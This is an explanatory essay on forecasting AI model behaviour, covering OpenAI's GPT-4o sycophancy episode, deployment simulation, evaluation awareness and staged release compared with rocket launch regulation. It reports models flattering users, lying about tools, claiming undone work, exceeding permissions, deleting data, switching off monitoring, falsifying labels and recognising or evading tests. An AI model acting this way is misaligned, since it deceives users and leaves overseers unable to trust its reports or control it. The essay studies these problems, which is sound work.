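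Worries about sudden jumps in ability still had some basis. When a user needs all ten steps of a task done, a model can suddenly become useful or dangerous even if its underlying performance improves smoothly. Forecasters also have to know which steps to measure before the ability appears. Smooth trends across models trained in similar ways give little assurance about what will happen when the training next changes, as the forecasts of early 2025 showed.

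### What behaviour in one setting leaves open

The forecasts so far have concerned how well a model will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even perfect knowledge of a model's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will choose to do in conditions where nobody has observed it.

The assumptions favour the observer. The AI acts as if it had a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and always picks the option that this model rates best on average. In the conditions where people have observed the AI, its beliefs about the effects of each option are exactly right, which the researchers call grounding. The observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and has unlimited data on every option.

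In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its patients fall into five equally common types, and only types 1 and 4 naturally have a certain blood pressure. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The researchers construct two world models that agree on everything the observer has seen but disagree about the new patients.

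| Conditions | Types who do well on A | Types who do well on B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either world model | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | B |
| With the second drug, under the first world model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | B |
| With the second drug, under the second world model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | A |

The data show how types 1 and 4 respond, because they already had that blood pressure. B works for both and A for only one, so B has a known lead of one type in five, or 0.2. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients, and nobody has seen how they respond at that blood pressure. In the worst case for B, all three do well on A and badly on B. In the best case, it's the reverse. B's true lead could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

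More generally, in the simplest version of the paper's first theorem, an observer can rule out A only if B's known lead, g, is greater than q, the share of cases never observed in the new conditions. The observer could have predicted that the AI would choose B if more than two thirds of the original patients had had that blood pressure and the results among them had been the same. More data on patients like the original ones would not have helped.

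Watching the AI in several different settings can narrow the range, but small errors in the AI's beliefs widen it. In one of the paper's calculations, such errors widen it to between −0.55 and 0.88. An observer who knows only that something will change, and not how, can't rule out any choice.

The theorem allows any world model that fits the data, however strange. People usually assume that a new setting works much like the old one unless they have a reason to think otherwise, and they are usually right. The proof shows that part of the confidence in their forecasts comes from this assumption, which more records from the old setting can't confirm. It doesn't show that the forecasts will fail. A developer can instead test the AI model in the new setting or try to learn how it reaches its decisions. Ariane's engineers could read their guidance unit's code, which is far easier to interpret than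 the inside of an AI model.

### Forecasting scores and forecasting conduct

The AIs with these two world models would get identical scores in their original setting. A benchmark score measures what a model can do when given a task, while conduct is what it does with the people, tools and instructions it encounters in use. Forecasts of scores work fairly well because one general factor raises nearly all of them together. There is much less reason to expect a similar factor for conduct, since a more capable model could behave better or worse.

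BenchPress (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) matched each benchmark with the other benchmark that best predicted it, and the median correlation was 0.97. The lowest correlation, 0.62, was for a set of safety tests. This is only one set of safety tests, and some of the high correlations come from as few as five models, so the gap between it and the other benchmarks may be smaller than it looks.

A test score can also overstate how well a model does real work. A March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A developer could therefore forecast a model's score on such a benchmark perfectly and still overestimate how useful the model would be.

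Another problem with tests of conduct is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In November 2026 Girit, Hariharan and Shor reported in the same series that recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from tests of ability. They had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests, and the models often noticed that a setting looked fake or that a task was a trap. Unlike a rocket, a model might recognise a test and behave better because of it. If it does, even a long run of good results is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

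Rare misbehavior is also harder to forecast than a benchmark score. An error of 4 or 5 points is tolerable in a benchmark forecast, but if a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, an error of one percentage point is 100 times the rate the developer wants to know. Forecasting misbehavior therefore takes far more test cases, and ones much closer to real use, which is why OpenAI has tried running unreleased models on real conversations that users had with earlier models.

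## OpenAI's forecasts of how new models would misbehave

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It started withdrawing the update four days later because the new version was sycophantic, or too focused on pleasing users. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had done well in most of OpenAI's tests. By 2026 the company was trying to forecast misbehaviour before release and had published enough detail for outsiders to judge the forecasts.

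### The tests that GPT-4o passed

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic was one of a series, and the model had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Rocket engineers fire whole stages on the ground to catch problems like this, which appear only when the parts are combined.

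The new version did generally well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those on behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so they had little bearing on whether the model was too agreeable to ordinary ones. OpenAI also compared the new version with the old one among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. But some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy.

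No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's researchers were studying related problems. Forced to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions, OpenAI relied on the test results, and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial with users took place under real operating conditions, which ground tests of rockets lack, because people used the new version for their own purposes. It still did not expose the fault, because OpenAI judged it by ratings, preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve, and did not measure flattery itself. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of ratings, so the trial partly checked whether that training had worked.

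OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release, even if the only evidence was hard to quantify. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, but it later concluded that no launch is "small". For a similar reason, Cross and Vesely counted a separate first flight for each modified Atlas rocket.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

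Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method that OpenAI has since developed. Deployment simulation gives an unreleased model real conversations from an earlier model's use, to estimate how often it will misbehave. It has five steps:

1. Choose recent conversations with the old model at random, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
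2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The new model, X, replies to conversations people had with the old model, Y, and r(X→Y) is the share of those replies that show a given misbehaviour. It is the forecast of r(X), the same share once people are using X. For instance, 20 bad replies in 200,000 would give a forecast of 10 per 100,000.

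The method uses questions that users have already asked, so nobody has to guess which ones will cause trouble. It also produces a number that people can later check and find wrong, which is usually not possible with a score on deliberately difficult questions.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results apply more to ordinary chat than to professional work.

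The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful or sexual content to false statements about what the model had done, and used GPT-5 as the grader. They compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. The first used each misbehaviour's rate in the previous model as the forecast. The second used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts exaggerate how often a model misbehaves, so the researchers used earlier models' results to convert the scores into real-world rates.

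### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and actual rates of 20 misbehaviours in each of three models. Across these 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

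Those figures are less impressive than they look. Some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly in order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that just repeat GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

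A developer deciding whether to release a model also wants to know which problems will get worse. The simulation can be compared with challenging prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of one of these changed by at least half between models. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and challenging prompts got it right in 7 (54 per cent). But three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, for which every model had scored zero, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the prompts in 7 out of 10.

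The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have done work it had not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
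| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts as true despite reasoning that they were not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation beat the assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. A few common misbehaviours dominate that average. The simulation did far better than the assumption on lying about tools but far worse on fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, its average score would have been better than the assumption's.

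The simulation was most useful where the rate of a misbehaviour changed a lot. It had a smaller error than an assumption of no change on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rate was more stable. Nobody knows before release which group a misbehaviour will fall into, but a developer who assumes no change will never foresee an increase. OpenAI could have learned from the simulation that lying about tools would roughly triple, which is the kind of information a developer needs when deciding whether to release a model.

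### When the researchers made the forecasts

OpenAI described the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had filed them publicly before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but after the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April. They first looked at the real rates the next day. They later found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison.

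| Forecasts | Simulation compared with assuming no change | Simulation compared with challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Worse (p = 0.64) | Better (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release | Better (p = 0.20) | Better (p = 0.006) |
| 20 April, after corrections | Worse (p = 0.66) | Better (p = 0.047) |

Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the other method. By the usual standard of 0.05, the forecasts from before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. After the researchers corrected the errors, the later forecasts narrowly beat challenging prompts. The researchers don't count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

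The headline results show what the method could do after an improvement that came too late for GPT-5.4's release. The researchers published all three versions, and nothing here suggests bad faith. A fair test of the improved method would be a forecast for a later model, filed before release and not revised afterward.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of cheating that OpenAI first noticed in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. This misleads users about where an answer came from, even though the behaviour seems trivial.

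It was also the simulation's worst failure. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate had more than tripled from 11.0 with GPT-5.2, whereas the forecast implied a fall of about 85%. The researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find out where the errors came from. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 real replies. Replaying its own conversations should give 40 again. If it gives only 20, some difference between the simulated and real environments has halved the rate. If replaying the previous model's conversations gives 16, the difference between old and new conversations accounts for the remaining factor of 1.25, and the total error is a factor of 2.5.

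In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the system that serves real users, and they have since corrected this. White and Tilney's examples from spaceflight include many similar faults, where a test differed from the flight for convenience in ways nobody thought important.

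Changes in what users asked mattered less than the researchers had expected. This is encouraging, but all four models were chat models from the same series, which people used in much the same way. The rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden increase in what a model can do or has access to.

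Deployment simulation tests a new model on inputs the old model received, so it can miss failures that only new kinds of input trigger. Recordings of Ariane 4 flights, for example, would not have exposed the overflow on Ariane 5. Similarly, if people give a more capable model longer tasks or control of their bank accounts, past conversations won't contain those situations.

### Misbehaviour that nobody had listed

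The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search on simulated replies from GPT-5.1 and found that it would have exposed calculator hacking before release. They consider this limited evidence because it covers one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about. Calculator hacking was the method's best discovery, but also the behaviour whose rate it predicted least accurately. Both are possible because a search needs only a few examples to find a fault, while estimating the fault's rate requires an accurate simulation.

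OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about one in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. After the release, it searched roughly 700,000 real conversations and found none, as predicted.

The threshold comes from a calculation. A misbehaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000. The researchers assumed that their search would find any misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. The chance of a one-in-35,000 misbehaviour appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5 per cent, so if there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour to find, the chance of missing one or more of them is at most 5 per cent.

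The conclusion depends on the assumption about the search, because an automated reader could pass over ten or even 100 examples of a subtle deception if it didn't recognise them as a problem. Before April 2025, OpenAI's measurements had failed to detect sycophancy, which was far more common than such a deception would be.

Even a perfect search could miss a lot of harm. If 700 million people each received one reply a week, a misbehaviour just below the threshold could still occur almost 20,000 times a week. The forecasts also have a lower limit, because OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The company still uses deliberately hostile tests to look for rare and severe failures.

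The forecasts also depend on the grader, which counts misbehaviour both in the simulation and in real use. If it overlooks a kind of lie in both, the forecast will look accurate when checked after release. Several of the 20 categories rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A grader can tell that a model knowingly stated something false only if the reasoning reveals it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, states that this model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

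### Simulating agents, and testing from outside

Replaying an AI agent's work is much harder than replaying a chat because the agent acts through tools. It may read hundreds of files, run programs and send messages, and each result affects what it does next. By the time of the simulation, the files and websites it used may have changed. Giving the unreleased model access to the real systems might cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict.

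Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to simulate the results of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To test the realism, they showed an AI judge one real and one simulated record and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. After that, the judge picked the simulated record 49.5 per cent of the time, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

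That shows the records looked real to one judge. It doesn't prove that the agent would behave the same way in real use, although misbehaviour rates in the simulated records were also close to the real ones when the researchers used the same model for both.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. With WildChat, the simulation correctly picked the better-behaved of two models about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outsider could use public chats to notice a large problem, but probably not to check a developer's forecast closely.

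### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is one reason OpenAI wanted to use real conversations, which give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

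Williams and colleagues measured the gap by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for metagaming, OpenAI's term for thinking about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked directly | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
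| Stated during an alignment test that it was being tested | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Thought about grading or monitoring during an alignment test | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked directly, classified 5.1 per cent of them as tests. The other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their real rates.

Models could recognise most of the traditional tests by their format, such as an exam question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves, and an ability test may still be valid if the model recognises it. The problem is more serious in an alignment test, where the developer wants to know what the model will do when it doesn't think anyone is checking.

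The results for later models are less reassuring. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra working on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. Those conversations came from several models, so part of the gap between 9.6 and 0.76 per cent may reflect differences between models rather than a flaw in the simulation. The judge of realism mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected of a perfect imitation.

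In the same simulation, GPT-6 Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data or switching off monitoring without permission, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. This is good evidence that the newer model behaved better on these tasks, unless it often recognised a test without mentioning it.

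Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that 41 to 51 per cent of its samples from GPT-6 Astra showed signs of awareness of being tested. In one test the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because signs of test awareness were so common and Apollo had only three days for the work.

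The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on most alignment tests were similar. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also thinks future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are too few to establish that prediction, but his doubt about the scores seems justified.

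Anthropic has examined models' internal activity to try to detect awareness of being tested that they don't express. In 43 per cent of its automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators linked such awareness to a choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

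A model that recognises an alignment test could look better or worse than it is. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises the test but wrongly concludes that the testers want it to obey every instruction, including dangerous ones. In that case the test would make the model look worse.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute raises the same question. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked simulated open-source software projects outside the exercise. When the institute ruled out internet use more explicitly, the model did this in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered that the setting might be fake, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much this affected its actions. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test overstates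 the danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before going beyond their permitted tasks.

### Why rockets have no equivalent

To see how much evaluation awareness could weaken a test, suppose a model misbehaves on 1 per cent of the tasks it believes are real, but never on those it recognises as tests. If it recognised none of the tests, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, only three of the 300 can reveal anything, and its chance of passing them all is 97 per cent. If it recognises 5 per cent, as GPT-5.2 did with simulated conversations when asked directly, the chance is about 6 per cent. The assumption that recognition always prevents misbehaviour is extreme, but under it, making the tests look real helps far more than running more of them.

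Rocket engineers do not have this problem, because a fuel line responds the same way to the same forces on a test stand and in flight. Ground tests can still mislead engineers, as with the Saturn V's igniter lines, but once they find the physical difference between test and flight, they can correct it and trust the result.

Signs that a situation is artificial are part of the information an AI model responds to, so an implausible name or an oddly tidy set of files could change what it does, even if neither has anything to do with the task. A more capable model may notice flaws in a test that its predecessor missed, so a developer who reuses the test may get weaker evidence from it. A rocket test stand, by contrast, doesn't become less realistic when engineers put a better engine on it.

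## Releasing stronger AI models in stages

The US government lets companies launch rockets that have an even chance of failing, as long as a failure is very unlikely to hurt anyone outside the launch operation. Some AI developers similarly limit the harm a new model could do at first, because they can't fully trust their tests of it. They may give the model to a small group before everyone else, or release a series of models, each a little stronger than the last.

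### How regulators allow a flight that may fail

A single set of rules, Part 450, has governed all launch licensing in the United States since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). Its limits on the risk of casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries, apply separately to every launch (eCFR, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*).

| Who or what is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches |
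| Any one member of the public | 1-in-1,000,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Workers at neighbouring sites, as a group | 2 expected casualties per 10,000 launches |
| Aircraft | 1-in-1,000,000 chance that dangerous debris hits one |

Launch companies worldwide have recently attempted about 320 orbital launches a year. If each launch carried the maximum risk allowed by the public limit, there would be one casualty about every 31 years.

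Expected casualties are an average over many imagined launches. Suppose a rocket fails with probability p, a failure causes c casualties on average, and a successful flight hurts nobody. The expected number of casualties is p × c. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the rocket has a 50 per cent chance of failing, c can be at most 0.0001/0.5, or 2 in 10,000. Even a rocket certain to fail would meet the limit if c was no more than 1 in 10,000.

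A company must also justify its value of p. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) starts from the record of similar rockets and uses the upper end of a 60 per cent confidence interval. For 1980 to 2002, it lists 8 failures in 11 launches for new developers and 5 in 18 for experienced ones. These figures are nearly the same as The Space Review's.

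| Launch | Failure probability | Most casualties allowed per 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| First launch by a new developer | 86% | 1.2 |
| The example above | 50% | 2 |
| First launch by an experienced developer | 40% | 2.5 |
| Eleventh launch after ten successes | 7% | 14 |

The harm a regulator allows differs by only a factor of about two between a beginner's first rocket and an experienced company's. The regulator can therefore make a sound decision even when quite unsure of a new rocket's failure rate. The flight path matters far more, because a failure over a city could hurt thousands of times as many people as one over open sea.

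A low average risk can also include a small chance of a disaster, so Part 450 has a second limit. If any foreseeable failure would cause more than 1 expected casualty in 1,000, the company must be able to abort the flight or must have shown the rocket is reliable enough. The first limit would allow the rocket in the last row up to 14 expected casualties in 10,000 if it failed, but the second would allow only 10 in 10,000 unless it met one of those conditions.

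### Cleared areas and aborted flights

Companies meet these limits mainly by keeping people away from debris. They work out which areas of land, sea and air to watch, close or evacuate. These areas must have a 97 per cent chance of containing all the dangerous debris from a normal flight, and must also cover places where a failure would put any one person at too much risk.

If a rocket leaves its safe path, an abort system shuts down its engines or destroys it. The system must also end a flight that can no longer achieve a useful mission if continuing would increase the danger to people below. Under the eCFR text, collecting data about a failure does not count as a useful mission, so engineers can't expose the public to extra risk by letting a failing rocket fly longer to learn what went wrong.

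Companies must include the chance that the abort system fails in their risk calculations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a runaway rocket would cause 0.1 casualties on average and one aborted in time would cause 0.0001. If the abort system fails once in 1,000 uses, the average for a failed flight is 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or just under 0.0002. If the rocket has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the average per launch is half that, just within the limit of 0.0001. Without the abort system, it would be 0.05, or 500 times the limit.

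When a company is unsure, it has to assume the worse case. The FAA's draft guide gives the example of a rocket whose failures are split equally between its two stages, give or take 10 percentage points. The company would assign 60 per cent of failures to the first stage for launches from Vandenberg in California, where that stage puts more people at risk, and 60 per cent to the second stage for launches from Cape Canaveral, where the second stage is the greater danger.

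These precautions reduce harm outside the cleared areas but do not eliminate it. Starship's seventh flight, for example, scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands.

An AI developer can imitate both precautions by restricting who uses a new model and by cutting off access when something goes wrong. But rocket engineers can use a vehicle's speed, height and weight to calculate how far its debris will travel. Nobody can yet calculate how far harm from an AI agent with internet access would spread, and there is no agreed measure of AI harm as simple as counting casualties.

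### More users or a stronger model

Staged release can mean giving one model to more and more people or releasing a series of models, each stronger than the last, and the two practices produce different evidence.

When a developer releases the same model to more users, evidence about it accumulates as it does over failure-free launches of a rocket. Ten times as many conversations without a certain misbehaviour support a claim that the misbehaviour is ten times rarer. This assumes that later users are like earlier ones, but they may bring new tasks, which would widen the operating envelope even though the model hasn't changed.

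When the model changes at each step, evidence from earlier steps counts for less. If the developer borrowed the FAA's method and gave conversations with the old model a weight of 0.1, a million of them would count as only 100,000 with the new one. For some behaviours the right weight is zero. If the old model couldn't write working attack software and the new one can, the old model's record of not attacking anyone is no evidence that the new one won't.

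Making each new model only slightly stronger than the last still helps, because fewer things change at once and the developer has fewer possible causes to check when behaviour gets worse. But even a small step can be unsafe, as SpaceX found with version 2 of Starship.

An early and well-known example is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a model that writes text. OpenAI announced it in February but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

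By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the public had been using smaller versions, so this was only weak evidence about the largest one. Two recent graduates had also published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, so withholding OpenAI's version until the last stage limited access less than it seemed to. OpenAI could stop after any stage, but it could not take back the versions it had already released, because anyone could download them.

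### The first users of GPT-5.6

In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use a new model first. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The head of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities.

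According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, a draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing so, unlike under Part 450, a developer may legally decline to take part and nobody has to show that expected harm is below a set limit. The order's tests cover only cybersecurity, so they would not have caught a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

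About three weeks after the order, before the framework was in place, officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. The first group was around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

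It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's limits were. Fortune (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which described its limits as voluntary, with Anthropic, which disputed a government order but had to take its models offline. OpenAI had just seen this happen to a rival, so it would have had good reason to agree to limits.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains what the company hoped to learn from the preview. Sol was the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI had trained the models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and separate programs checked answers as the models wrote them. In risky cases, these programs could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. This is a little like a rocket's abort system, except that the developer can restart the answer after a false alarm.

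OpenAI wanted to know whether these safeguards prevented misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. The preview could test for interference much better than for misuse, because the government had approved companies it trusted, so there were probably few or no attackers among the early users. OpenAI therefore had to get its evidence about attackers mostly from people and programs it used to imitate them. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on an older Nvidia chip, to search for ways around the safeguards, and it also hired outside experts.

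OpenAI later widened access but did not give everyone the same model. An OpenAI help page lists Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three, as the default for free users and Sol as available only to paying customers. The company was therefore using both kinds of staging at once. Experience with Luna won't necessarily reveal Sol's problems, and those that appear only in Sol will show up first among paying customers.

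### What a limited release can detect

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 conversations give only a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it. It takes about 300,000 conversations to reach 95 per cent.

| Conversations in the limited release | Behaviour occurring once in 1,000 | Once in 100,000 | Once in 10 million |
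|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |
| 3 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 26% |

Suppose 20 companies each hold 500 conversations a day with a new model for 30 days. Those 300,000 conversations are enough to find most problems that occur at least once in 100,000 conversations, but they have a 97 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, that behaviour will appear about ten times daily.

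Someone also has to recognise the behaviour. If reviewers notice only one case in five, the chance of finding the one-in-100,000 behaviour in 300,000 conversations drops from 95 to 45 per cent, and the developer would need 1.5 million conversations to bring it back to 95 per cent. When OpenAI tried its sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small group of users, it was not measuring flattery, so a larger group might not have helped.

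A developer can't tell how common a behaviour is from a single case. One case in 300,000 conversations is consistent with a rate anywhere from about one in 12 million to one in 54,000. After one serious case, the developer may have to decide whether to continue without knowing whether the public would encounter the behaviour every few hours or more than once a minute.

Who the early users are can matter more than how many there are. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 conversations with people in a mental health crisis, and never with anyone else. If those conversations make up 1 per cent of public use, the overall rate is one in 100,000, and a limited release with the same share would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the behaviour in 300,000 conversations. If they make up only 0.1 per cent of the limited release, the chance falls to 26 per cent. If the first users are all businesses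 with programming work, the chance may be close to zero however long the release lasts.

One remedy is to choose early users who resemble later ones, but this conflicts with choosing people who are unlikely to cause harm. A developer could add small, varied groups one at a time and check each group's results separately. For ordinary chat, it can also test the model through deployment simulation, which uses hundreds of thousands of old conversations and exposes no one to the new model. A limited release therefore adds the most information about uses that were not possible with earlier models.

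### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rules for new tests

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and Codex the next month. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the company's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it accurately reported its actions.

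This is good evidence that tests before release can change a company's decision. It also shows that a version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed, since the step from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1 sounds minor but behaviour got worse on at least two measures. A count of how often new models go wrong should include GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the public never used it.

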